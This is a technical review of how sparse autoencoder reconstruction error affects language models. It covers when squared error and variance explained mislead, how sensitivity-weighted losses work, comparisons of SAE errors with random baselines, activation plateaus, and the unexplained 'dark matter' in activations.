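The dot product of the loss gradient and the added vector was a much better predictor, especially for small perturbations and in later layers. F is also built from loss gradients. Let **g***ᵥ* be the gradient of the loss when the next token is *v*. F is the average of **g***ᵥ***g***ᵥ*ᵀ over tokens drawn from the model's predictions, so **e**ᵀF**e** is the average of (**g***ᵥ*·**e**)². On any one token, the loss can go up or down in proportion to the error. These first-order changes average to zero over the model's own predictions, leaving the squared term.

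Bernas and colleagues looked for reconstructions that have high squared error but preserve the model's output. They split activations into components with four standard methods, such as singular value decomposition, and gave each component a weight between 0 and 1. They chose the weights either to reduce squared error or to keep the model's output distribution the same, penalizing the total weight in both cases. The results are medians over seven models.

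| Weights chosen to preserve | Share of total weight kept | Squared error relative to guessing the mean | KL divergence relative to the original loss | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.9% | 0.37 points |
| The output | 6.6% | 0.959 | 2.0% | 0.80 points |

The second set of reconstructions had an FVU of 0.96, barely better than using the mean activation, yet it changed the predictions only slightly more than the first set did. The test data contained one token position per text, so the other positions seem to have kept their original activations. Later layers could then have recovered some of the lost information through attention, which would make this a milder test than replacing the activations at every position. The reconstructions also didn't come from SAEs. Even so, such a large squared error did so little harm that squared error seems unlikely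 to be a reliable measure of how well a reconstruction preserves the information the model uses.

### How variance hides error

Even if every direction mattered equally to the output, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) could make a poor reconstruction look excellent. FVU divides the squared error by the total variance, and a single direction can supply nearly all of that variance.

Massive activations, the enormous values at certain positions, have this effect. The direction in which activations vary most is called the first principal component. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of the models they studied it holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. If *w*₁ is its share, FVU is a weighted average:

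FVU = *w*₁ × FVU(first component) + (1 − *w*₁) × FVU(everything else).

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, since errors there would dominate the training loss. The first term is then close to zero, and the FVU of the remaining components is about 1/(1 − *w*₁) times the reported FVU. Delisle and Tan call this multiplier the dominance factor, and it matched their measurements to within 0.2%. In Qwen2.5 7B, *w*₁ is 99.888%, so the factor is about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first component.

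To test whether this component also causes the damage to the model, they remove it before training and restore it afterwards, a method they call bypass. The table gives their results for six of the nine models, with the loss increases from splicing in nats.

| Model | Variance in first component | FVU | FVU outside first component | Splice cost | Splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
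| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The reported FVU doesn't predict which of these models have a higher splice cost. Gemma 2 9B has an FVU 180 times that of Qwen2.5 7B but a lower splice cost. Leaving out the first component makes FVU a better measure of the size of the error, but it still doesn't rank the models by splice cost. Pythia 70M has the lowest FVU outside the first component and the second-highest splice cost in the table.

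Bypass cut the loss increase from splicing in the SAE reconstruction by 44% in Qwen2.5 7B but by only 2.8% in Gemma 2 9B. The size of the dominant component can't be the whole reason, because Llama 3.1 8B's is almost as large as Qwen's and bypass cut the increase by only 3.2% there. A better explanation is how many latents the standard SAE uses for that component. At positions with massive activations, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B use about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that partly overlap with the dominant component. These positions make up less than 3% of the text. On ordinary tokens, the GPT-2 SAE uses only about 3 such latents and the Pythia SAE about 1, but the Qwen SAE still uses 27. Bypass frees these latents to represent other directions, so it can help much more in Qwen.

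Bypass carries one extra number, the size of the first component. To offset this, Delisle and Tan reduced the number of active latents to 63. The Qwen SAE still kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstructing the rest of the activation, so the extra number accounts for almost none of that improvement.

Massive activations explain why an SAE can capture 99.96% of the variance and still raise the model's loss, but they don't account for most of the increase. With bypass, the Qwen SAE still misses 22% of the variance outside the first component and raises the loss by 0.065 nats. In most of the other models, bypass hardly changes the loss increase.

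The dominant component also matters to the model, so it is worth reconstructing accurately. Replacing it with its average value raised the loss of Qwen2.5 7B from 2.58 to 8.44 nats, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.60 to 4.61. In Llama, using the average for each token position instead of the overall average brought the loss back to 2.60, so the component there seems to carry little information beyond the token's position.

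But high variance doesn't always mean high importance. Doing the same to the second principal component barely changed the loss in Qwen2.5 7B and lowered it from 2.76 to 2.67 in Gemma 2 9B.

The problem is less severe in many of the SAEs that people use. Delisle and Tan found that FVU outside the first component was typically only 2% to 5% higher than total FVU in Gemma Scope, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice total FVU. Preprocessing is much of the reason the gap is often small. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it, so the massive ones no longer dominate. For one of these SAEs, the ratio of FVU outside the first component to total FVU was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. OpenAI rescaled GPT-4's activations in the same way, so massive activations are probably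 not the main reason its GPT-4 SAE had such a large effect on the model.

Variance explained can also be misleading when comparing small models with larger ones from the same family. A research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, compares SAEs with eight active latents at the middle of two Pythia models. The SAE explained 81% of the variance in the 70-million-parameter model and 96% in the 410-million-parameter one, but splicing in the reconstructions raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger one's by 77%. The squared error per token was almost four times as large in the larger model, but the variance was 18 times as large, so the error was a smaller fraction of it. At all six sparsity levels, from 8 to 256 active latents, the larger model had both more variance explained and a larger relative increase in loss.

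Short training turned out to be part of the cause, as these SAEs had trained on only 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens and 32 active latents, splicing raised the loss by 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, reversing the earlier order. The comparison was not repeated at eight active latents, where the gap had been widest. The confidence intervals there overlapped, so the evidence that larger models suffer more at equal sparsity is weak. There is much stronger evidence against comparing the models by variance explained, because it comes from the measured errors and variances.

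### When squared error is a fair guide

The strongest evidence in favour of squared error is the power laws that Gao and colleagues found when they varied only the SAE's width. These laws can hold only if the model's sensitivity to the average error direction stays constant or changes smoothly as the SAE grows, at least where the quadratic approximation is accurate. Widening an SAE apparently doesn't move its errors into unusually harmful or harmless directions.

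An SAE's design can change how much harm a given squared error does. TopK SAEs increase the model's loss less than other SAEs with the same squared error, so their errors seem to lie in directions that affect its output less.

SAE designs that reduce squared error usually also reduce the increase in loss. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) compares a new activation function with earlier ones on GPT-2 small, using two collections of text. The SAE with the new function had the lowest squared error and a smaller increase in loss than the others at every dictionary size.

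Preprocessing, however, can increase the reconstruction error and still lower the loss. Delisle and Tan whitened the activations before training, rescaling them so that their variance was more even across directions. For Qwen2.5 7B, this multiplied the total FVU by 2.4 but lowered the spliced model's loss from 2.505 to 2.465 nats. The SAE had become less accurate on the first component and more accurate on everything else. In GPT-2, whitening also slightly reduced the error outside the first component, but the spliced model's loss rose from 4.114 to 4.136 nats. Neither the total FVU nor the FVU outside the first component would have predicted the change in loss for both models.

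Squared error is therefore a reasonable guide when comparing SAEs of the same design, trained at the same site in the same model, with the same preprocessing and number of active latents. Under these conditions, it is probably reliable for choosing a width or learning rate. It becomes unreliable when any of them changes, and a splice test takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip it.

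### Weighting the reconstruction loss by sensitivity

Training the SAE on **e**ᵀF**e** instead of squared error could correct how the directions are weighted, but F is different for every token in every context, and computing it takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues note that for a model with 8 billion parameters, building the Jacobian at a single activation takes thousands of passes through the later layers. Their approximation, which they use for steering, still takes a few hundred partial passes per case, and SAE training covers millions or billions of tokens.

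There are cheaper ways to estimate the same quantity:

- One can draw a token from the model's predictions, compute the gradient **g** of its loss and use (**g**·**e**)² as the penalty. This averages to exactly **e**ᵀF**e** and takes one backward pass per sample, but a single sample is noisy. Using the token that actually came next saves the sampling, but Bernas and colleagues point out that the result need not equal F.
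- One can average F over many contexts and use the same matrix for every token. Since **e**ᵀF**e** is the squared length of F^(1/2)**e**, this amounts to multiplying the activations by F^(1/2) and training an ordinary SAE on the result. The average loses whatever is particular to each context.
- One can keep only the diagonal of F, which gives each coordinate its own weight. *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* (2026) does this to compress a vision model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The diagonal ignores interactions between coordinates, which is probably a worse approximation in the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special meaning.

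Olmo and colleagues tried putting gradients into the SAE's loss, but training tended to be unstable and take a lot of compute, so they used the gradients to choose the active latents instead. Their "gradient SAE" ranks latents as TopK does, but adds a second term to each latent's value. This term is the value multiplied by the size of the gradient along the latent's decoder direction, and it estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off. The SAE still trains on squared error, but it has to reconstruct the activation using latents that affect the output.

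On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the gradient SAEs had about the same squared error as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity and raised the loss slightly less, mainly when more latents were active. They also had fewer dead latents (ones that never activate), with 34% versus 43% at 32 active latents. The improvement in loss warrants caution because the gradient depends on the token that actually comes next, so an SAE that uses it during testing chooses its latents with some information about that token.

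*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a term to the squared error that penalises changes in what linear decoders (simple classifiers applied to the activation) can read from the reconstruction. In a trial on GPT-2 small, a small weight on this term reduced decoder distortion by at least 10% while keeping the squared error within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. There must therefore be many solutions with nearly the same squared error, some of which preserve much more of this information than others. The paper warns, however, that the model's own later layers may not be able to use information that a new decoder can read from the reconstruction.

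There is still little direct evidence on training SAEs with F itself. Picozzi reports that using this measure of distance instead of the ordinary one improves dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), a study of how SAE errors scale at different layers, argues that F is the more natural measure but leaves a training objective based on it to future work.

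Steering experiments give some idea of how much SAEs might gain from using F. Wang and colleagues looked for changes to an activation that would alter the form of a verb, such as "run" to "runs", while disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible. When they treated all directions as equally sensitive instead of using F, the unwanted KL divergence was larger by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.8 in Llama 3 8B and 2.5 in Qwen3 8B. A similar improvement for SAEs would be substantial, but in a model like GPT-2, most of the loss increase from splicing in reconstructions would remain.

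If the loss were based only on F, an SAE could make very large errors in the many directions where F is close to zero while barely increasing the loss. Its reconstructions might then be far from any real activation, and F, which is calculated at the original activation, would no longer describe how the model behaves there. Keeping some squared error in the loss limits these errors. Training directly on the KL divergence avoids the approximation but requires running the later layers at every training step.

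## Whether SAE errors are worse than random errors of the same size

SAE errors could be more or less harmful than most errors of the same size, depending on their direction. One test is to replace each activation with a random vector at the same distance from it as the SAE's reconstruction, and compare how much the two replacements change the model's predictions. Wes Gurnee (2024) ran this test in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* and found that the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions much more. Later work traced most of the difference to the kind of random vector Gurnee had used.

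### Gurnee's comparison

Gurnee tested Bloom's residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens of text, in passages of 128 tokens. The random replacement for an activation **x** is **x** + ε**u**, where ε is the distance from **x** to its SAE reconstruction. The unit vector **u** is equally likely to point in any direction, which makes the noise isotropic.

Gurnee replaced the activations at every position, one layer at a time. Depending on the layer, the KL divergence from the intact model was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the SAE reconstructions as with the random vectors, and the loss increase was two to four times as large. The whole distribution of KL values was higher, so the gap didn't come from a few very bad predictions. For SAEs on attention outputs, where Gurnee had expected a smaller gap, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

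Shrinkage, which makes reconstructions too short, does not seem to explain the damage. When Gurnee rescaled the original activation to the length of its reconstruction without changing its direction, the KL divergence stayed close to zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length made the damage slightly worse. This is because the closest vector to **x** at an angle θ has length ‖**x**‖cos θ, so stretching it to the full length moves it further away. With cos θ = 0.9, the squared error rises from 19% to 20% of ‖**x**‖².

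Another possibility was that SAE errors at different positions resemble each other and add up, while independent random errors partly cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced only token 32 in each of 16,000 passages and tracked the predictions from that token on. All the divergences were smaller, but the SAE reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as the random vector, both at token 32 and at the next token. At the last layer, this held only for token 32.

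The effect varies a lot between tokens. For each of a few individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the effect of the SAE reconstruction with the effects of 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and many others did far more. The best predictor of a large gap between the SAE and random effects at one layer was a large gap for the same token at other layers, so some tokens in context seem consistently hard for SAEs. Gurnee couldn't find what they had in common. Token frequency didn't correlate with the gap. The tokens with the largest average gaps looked rare, but probably only because averages over a few occurrences are noisy.

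Gurnee offered several possible causes without settling on one:

- Isotropic noise may be a bad baseline, because activations don't spread equally in all directions and the model may ignore many of the directions that the noise falls in.
- SAEs may drop features that are active very often or in large groups. GPT-2's position vectors span about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing a token's position exactly could use up 20 latents. A mention of Central Park might activate features for New York City, New York State and the United States as well. The sparsity penalty favours representing a few of these accurately, when a rough version of all of them might serve the model better.
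- Some features may not be single directions at all.
- The SAEs may have had too little training, or the wrong sparsity for some layers, since all of them had about the same L0.
- GPT-2 may be unusual.

### Why isotropic noise does so little damage

Gurnee illustrated the first of these with a 1,000-dimensional space in which activations use only 500 dimensions and the rest have little effect on the model's output. Half of a random error's squared length then has almost no effect. Under the quadratic approximation for small errors, an error of the same size confined to the 500 dimensions that activations use would do about twice as much damage. To produce a ratio of 4.5 this way, 78% of the dimensions would need to have no effect, which seems like a lot.

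But the model doesn't have to ignore any dimension completely. It is enough for it to be more sensitive in the directions where activations vary more. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, *n* the number of dimensions and F the sensitivity matrix from the quadratic approximation. Errors that follow Σ then do about

*n* tr(FΣ) / (tr(F) tr(Σ))

times as much damage as isotropic errors of the same length, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose that 100 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 80% of the variance, and that the model is ten times as sensitive to them as to the others. Isotropic errors meet an average sensitivity of (100 × 10 + 668 × 1)/768 = 2.2, and errors that follow the activations meet 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2. The ratio is 3.8, well within Gurnee's range, with nothing odd about the SAE.

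### Activation plateaus

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel directly criticized the isotropic baseline in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reporting that isotropic noise affects GPT-2 much less than noise with the covariance of real activations. They mainly studied how the output changes as a perturbation grows. They perturbed the last token's activation in ten-token passages, at the input to the second block. The KL divergence barely changed until they had rotated a real activation by about 40°, but it rose immediately when they started from a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

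One proposed explanation is error correction. A model that stores features in superposition has constant interference between them, so it needs to suppress small, spurious readings. A random perturbation changes thousands of features slightly, and the model can suppress these changes as noise. A perturbation along one feature should exceed the threshold for suppression at a smaller size.

To test this last prediction without knowing the true features, Heimersheim and Mendel moved an activation towards either another real activation or a covariance-matched random point. The output changed sooner on the way to the real activation. In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the post expressing less confidence in this result, because moving a fraction α of the way from **x** to a target **t** gives (1 − α)**x** + α**t**, which erases part of the original activation as well as adding something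 new.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that directions that include this subtraction change the output more than directions that don't. Without the subtraction, real and covariance-matched directions had almost the same effect. It isn't obvious why the subtraction would have increased the effect of real directions more, since both kinds included it, but the original difference is now weak evidence that the model responds specially to features.

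There is better evidence for the plateaus themselves. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak et al. (2024) looked for them in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and gradually moved the last token's activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. In trained models, the output typically stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly, then stayed nearly constant again, as though the path had crossed a single boundary between two "stable regions". In untrained models, it changed steadily. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. Janiak et al. saw similar behaviour in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma.

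The MLP layers seem to cause the plateaus. In GPT-2 Large, holding the attention outputs fixed along such a path hardly changes the curve, while holding the MLP outputs fixed removes the plateaus. Each layer flattens the plateaus and sharpens the boundary between them a little more, so they are clearest when many layers lie between the perturbation and the output. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the correction mainly to the MLP layers.

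Because of plateaus, SAE errors could be worse than random ones at some error sizes but not at others. A small isotropic error may stay on the plateau and have almost no effect, while a large one crosses the edge. This might explain a result Logan Riggs posted in a comment on Gurnee's post. Unlike Gurnee, Riggs found random perturbations very damaging at GPT-2's first attention layer. The SAE there was less accurate than Gurnee's, so the matching random errors were larger. That layer is also unusually fragile. Riggs suggested that SAE errors might be worse than random ones when small but better when large.

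### A better baseline

For a fairer test, Lee and Heimersheim used random directions that follow the spread of real activations without subtracting the activation being perturbed. They took the difference between two unrelated activations, **x**₁ − **x**₂, and scaled it to the length of the SAE error. Both activations come from other text in the "real mixture", and from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations in the "cov-random mixture". In both cases, the mean cancels and the difference tends to point in directions where activations vary most. If activations are sums of features, a real mixture is also a combination of feature directions that increases some features and decreases others.

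They then repeated Gurnee's comparison on GPT-2 small, using Bloom's SAEs and about 2 million tokens. They got the same result as Gurnee against isotropic noise, but the SAEs' average KL divergence was much closer to that of the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs from two sources, at several sparsity levels, had nearly the same average KL divergence as the cov-random mixture.

Lee's longer post on the experiments describes the SAE errors at the other layers as sometimes less harmful than the cov-random mixture and sometimes more harmful. The baseline, the SAEs or something about particular layers could explain this, but Lee does not determine which.

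The match at layer 6 also holds at other error sizes. Lee and Heimersheim stretched the error vectors to lengths of up to 101; for comparison, two unrelated activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. For ordinary SAEs, the divergence stayed close to the cov-random curve, with a plateau followed by a roughly linear rise.

Similar averages don't mean that the errors are similar. Covariance-matched perturbations put most of their length into the directions where activations vary most, which are also the directions that SAEs tend to reconstruct best. An SAE error could therefore be equally harmful while pointing in different directions. The averages also can't show whether the very harmful reconstructions in Gurnee's 500-vector test would still be unusually harmful compared with the new baseline. A more direct control would be to add the SAE error from a different token, scaled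 to the length of the current token's own error. This would keep the directions in which SAEs usually err but break the connection between an error and its own token.

### Could harmful errors be a good sign?

In the discussion under Gurnee's post, one commenter argued that the result might count in favour of SAEs, because learning better directions can make an SAE's errors look worse next to isotropic noise. Suppose later layers take dot products of the activation with certain directions and ignore any below a threshold. In 768 dimensions, a random error of length 10 changes a typical dot product by about 10/√768, or 0.36, which may well fall below the threshold. If the SAE has learned the right directions but gets the latent values slightly wrong, an error of the same length is concentrated in a few of those directions and changes each of their dot products by several units.

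The commenter proposed comparing two ways of changing an SAE reconstruction. The first slightly changes the values of the latents that are already active, so that L0 stays the same, and decodes the result. The second adds a random vector that moves the original reconstruction by the same distance. If the SAE has found directions the model uses, changing the latents should do more damage than adding the random vector.

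Gurnee liked the argument but thought the full explanation was more complicated. If the argument were right, SAE reconstructions should always be much worse than random vectors, and the random vectors should differ little from each other. The 500-vector test showed more variation than that. The commenter was also unsure how the argument would apply to an SAE with errors in its directions as well as its latent values.

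Another commenter suggested that the SAEs were missing some features, and Gurnee agreed that something like this was probably happening. A missing feature also leaves an error along a direction that the model uses, so a large effect on the output could come from either an SAE with good directions or one with large gaps. The proposed test avoids this problem because it leaves what the SAE missed unchanged. But its random vector would have to be covariance-matched to avoid repeating the flaw in the original comparison.

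Lee and Heimersheim perturbed GPT-2's activations along the decoder directions of inactive latents. For all the SAEs, these directions had more effect than isotropic noise. Whether they had more effect than the cov-random mixture depended on the SAE's sparsity and training method. Latents from sparser SAEs had larger effects, but Lee's post points out that this might only be because their directions lie closer to the main axes of variation.

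Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the threshold idea on larger models. If each feature has its own threshold, a perturbation split between two features should have less effect than one of the same length along a single feature. They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B towards pairs of directions and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how far they had to go before a late layer changed by a set amount. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the components of the perturbation along the two directions, each divided by the amount needed along that direction alone. They fitted the points where the change reached the set amount with

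|*r*₁|^*p* + |*r*₂|^*p* = 1.

If *p* = 2, mixtures work as well as the pure directions, as the quadratic approximation predicts. If *p* is larger and the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as long as a pure direction to have the same effect. The average *p* was 2.28 for the 33 most active latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.14 to 2.47. The averages for random directions, principal components and averaged differences between real activations were between 2.03 and 2.05.

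The model seems to treat these SAE directions specially, but only slightly. A *p* of 2.28 means that an even mixture has to be about 4% longer, compared with 41% if the thresholds were completely independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true features might give higher values, because in a toy model with known features, *p* fell quickly as the directions moved away from those features. They tested SAE latents only in Gemma. Directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", gave a *p* above 2 in all six models they tried, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They also acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a general robustness the model has learned, without any correction of interference.

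This somewhat supports the commenter's premise that SAEs find directions the model uses, but it doesn't show that SAE errors lie along those directions.

### How realistic are the synthetic activations?

The new baseline matches the covariance of real activations, but covariance doesn't capture all of their structure. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tried to build realistic activations from SAE latents. They started from a real activation at the input to GPT-2 small's second block, moved it towards different kinds of target activation, and recorded the distance at which the final layer's output changed fastest. Real and random targets were both about 40 units away on average.

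| Target | Average distance at the fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| Latents with realistic frequencies and angles between them | 21.7 |
| Latents with realistic frequencies only | 24.8 |
| Covariance-matched random point | 26.2 |

Combining latents chosen only by how often they are active produced poor imitations of real activations. The imitations were much closer when the latents were also chosen so that their directions had realistic angles to the strongest latent. Part of this improvement arose because the less realistic targets were further from the starting point. Even the better imitations had less pronounced plateaus around them than real activations do.

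Giglemiani and colleagues also used SAE reconstructions of real activations as targets. These behaved almost exactly like the real activations, with the sharp change coming slightly later. This suggests that a reconstruction keeps most of what makes the model respond to an activation as it would to a real one. But it is only indirect evidence about splicing, because the experiment moved activations towards the reconstruction of a *different* activation, while splicing replaces an activation with its own reconstruction. The directions used also include the subtraction that Lee and Heimersheim criticised.

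Covariance-matched points are also easy to tell from real activations in newer models. Finlayson and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, natural activations generally get longer as they pass through the layers, while synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance grow less and often shrink. At the layer that best separates them, the natural activation grew more than the synthetic one in 96.5% to 99.7% of pairs, depending on the model. They also found that layers tend to push two natural activations apart, as if each had its own basin, while synthetic ones usually share one. After several more layers, the synthetic activations start to grow like natural ones, which fits the idea that the model corrects them.

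These findings suggest that the cov-random mixture is an imperfect stand-in for realistic errors. They probably don't overturn the layer 6 result, because differences between real activations gave almost the same divergence there as differences between synthetic ones. But adding the difference between two real activations to a third doesn't necessarily produce an activation the model would encounter on real text.

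No one seems to have published a repeat of Gurnee's comparison on a larger model, with either kind of baseline, so the evidence about SAE errors comes mostly from GPT-2 small. In that model, they do roughly as much damage as other errors of the same length that follow the spread of real activations, with unexplained differences between layers, so "pathological" was probably too strong a word. But the choice of baseline doesn't change how much SAE errors increase the loss. Gurnee's measurements also show that errors of the same length can do less than half as much damage if they point in directions to which the model is less sensitive. Isotropic noise does less damage for this reason, but it isn't constrained by sparsity, and it is unclear how far the errors of a sparse reconstruction could be shifted toward those directions.

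## What the unexplained error, or "dark matter", consists of

Researchers call the part of a model's activations that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". Some of it may be ordinary features that the SAE has too few latents to learn, which a wider SAE should learn. Some may have a structure that no sum of a few directions captures well, and widening the SAE would do little to reduce that part. Shi and colleagues warn that papers also use the term for the unexplained share of a circuit diagram or of a set of prompts, neither of which is comparable with unexplained variance.

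### The error floor

In their work on scaling, Gao and colleagues measured how the error of TopK SAEs on models of the GPT-4 family depends on the number of latents, *n*, and the number active at a time, *k*. As long as *k* was small, this formula fitted well:

FVU = *A*(*k*) *n*^(−α(*k*)) + *B*(*k*)

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, but the second depends only on *k*. For 64 active latents, the fitted exponent α and floor *B* are both 0.19. An SAE with 16 million latents would have an FVU of 0.26, and the floor would make up more than two thirds of it. The floor falls slowly as the number of active latents increases, from 0.20 with 32 to 0.18 with 128.

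Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, since a large enough SAE could have a latent for every possible activation, but they added a term for one because the fit was much worse without it. They tentatively suggest that activations contain components ranging from more structured ones to pure noise. To see how noise would behave, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the same number as GPT-2 small's activations. The scaling exponent was about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for the real activations. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents with an exponent of 0.26 and about 33 million times as many with 0.04, so a noisy component would look like a floor at any width anyone could train.

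In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found a similar floor at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 60 active latents. Shi and colleagues give the fit for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as 0.186 + 2.708*n*^(−0.317), where *n* is the number of latents in the SAE. By this fit, going from 16,000 latents to a million would lower the FVU from 0.31 to 0.22, and no further widening would take it below 0.186.

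Both floors are extrapolations beyond the widths that anyone has tested. *The Geometric Wall* points out that the wider and narrower SAEs in Gemma Scope had different amounts of training, which could explain part of the flattening in the Gemma results.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues then studied the error vector, **e** = **x** − **x̂**, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from a large text corpus, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the rest.

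The first regression predicted the size of the error, ‖**e**‖², from the activation **x**. It explained 70% to 95% of the variance in most cases but did worse in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active latents, did much worse. Token identity was a better predictor than the activation only in the first few layers.

The second regression fitted a matrix B and a constant vector **b** to make B**x** + **b** as close as possible to the whole error vector **e**. The average R² (the share of variance explained) ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 across SAEs. It was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents.

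Although an SAE is nonlinear, a linear function of **x** can predict its error if the SAE has failed to learn some directions. Suppose it has no latent for a direction **u**, a unit vector perpendicular to everything it has learned. Its error along **u** is then (**u**·**x**)**u**, which is linear in **x**. Engels and colleagues interpret the high R² to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

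Shrinkage would also produce a linearly predictable error, but it cannot be the only source here. An SAE that returned 0.9**x** would have an error of exactly 0.1**x**, and Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage were the only source, however, the predicted error would point in the same direction as **x**, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The measured cosine similarity was about 0.5.

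The R² for the error vector is an average over its coordinates. Shi and colleagues point out that this average need not equal the share of the total error that the regression explains. For example, if one coordinate has a variance of 9 and an R² of 0.2, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.8, the average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains only 26% of the total variance. So when Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable, this is best read as a rough figure.

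### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression splits the SAE's error into two parts:

linear error = B**x** + **b**

nonlinear error = **e** − (B**x** + **b**)

The reconstruction and the two errors add up to **x**. The nonlinear FVU is the FVU that would remain if one added the linear error back to the reconstruction. If R² now stands for the share of the total squared error that the regression predicts,

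nonlinear FVU = FVU × (1 − R²).

Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.25 and the regression predicts half of this error. Its nonlinear FVU is then 0.125. If a wider SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and the regression predicts 37.5% of its error, its nonlinear FVU is 0.20 × 0.625, also 0.125. The wider SAE's total error is smaller only because the linearly predictable part is smaller.

Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear FVU at a fixed L0 stayed about the same as SAE width increased more than tenfold. It fell when more latents were active. At the other layers they examined, it also fell somewhat with width, although there were few SAEs to compare. If the middle-layer trend continues, widening an SAE would never remove its nonlinear error. Some linear error would also remain, because the fitted floor for the total error is higher than the constant level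 of the nonlinear part.

Large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicts a larger SAE's error on that token well, though less well as the difference in size grows. On individual tokens in a sample of 100, the linear error shrank as SAE width increased, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed constant. Gurnee had noticed that some tokens are hard for SAEs at several layers, and these results extend the pattern to SAEs of different sizes at the same layer. Someone designing a new kind of SAE can therefore estimate from small ones where a large one would fail.

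### How different are the two parts?

A regression can split any vector into two parts, so the split matters only if the parts behave differently. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,000 latents. They chose that SAE because the two parts of its error were about equally large. The new SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, and the one trained on linear error had an FVU of 0.54. They also had a language model describe each latent from examples of text that activated it, then predict from the description alone whether the latent would be active on other text. Latents from the SAE trained on linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

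These differences are small and come from a single SAE. It seems at least as important that both new SAEs left more than half of the variance of their inputs unexplained. According to the fit above, a 16,000-latent SAE trained on the original activations leaves only about 31% unexplained. Even the linear error is hard to describe with a few directions at a time, either because its features are very rare or because much of it isn't sparse.

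Another test checks how well a linear function can predict the size of each part of the error. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular features **y***ᵢ*, each of length one, and each feature is either absent or present with a fixed strength *sᵢ*. The squared length of the vector is then the sum of *sᵢ*² over the features present. The vector's dot product with Σ *sᵢ***y***ᵢ*, summed over all features, is the same number, so a linear function predicts the squared length perfectly. Real features overlap and vary in strength, but the prediction should still be fairly good. Across 329 SAEs, Engels and colleagues could predict the squared length of the activation almost perfectly from the activation. They could predict the size of the linear error better than the size of the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

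This test can distinguish sparse features from simple noise. Reversing the sign of a Gaussian vector leaves its length unchanged, so no linear function of the vector can predict that length. The test would not detect noise whose size depends on the context, because the activation could contain information about the context that helps predict the size.

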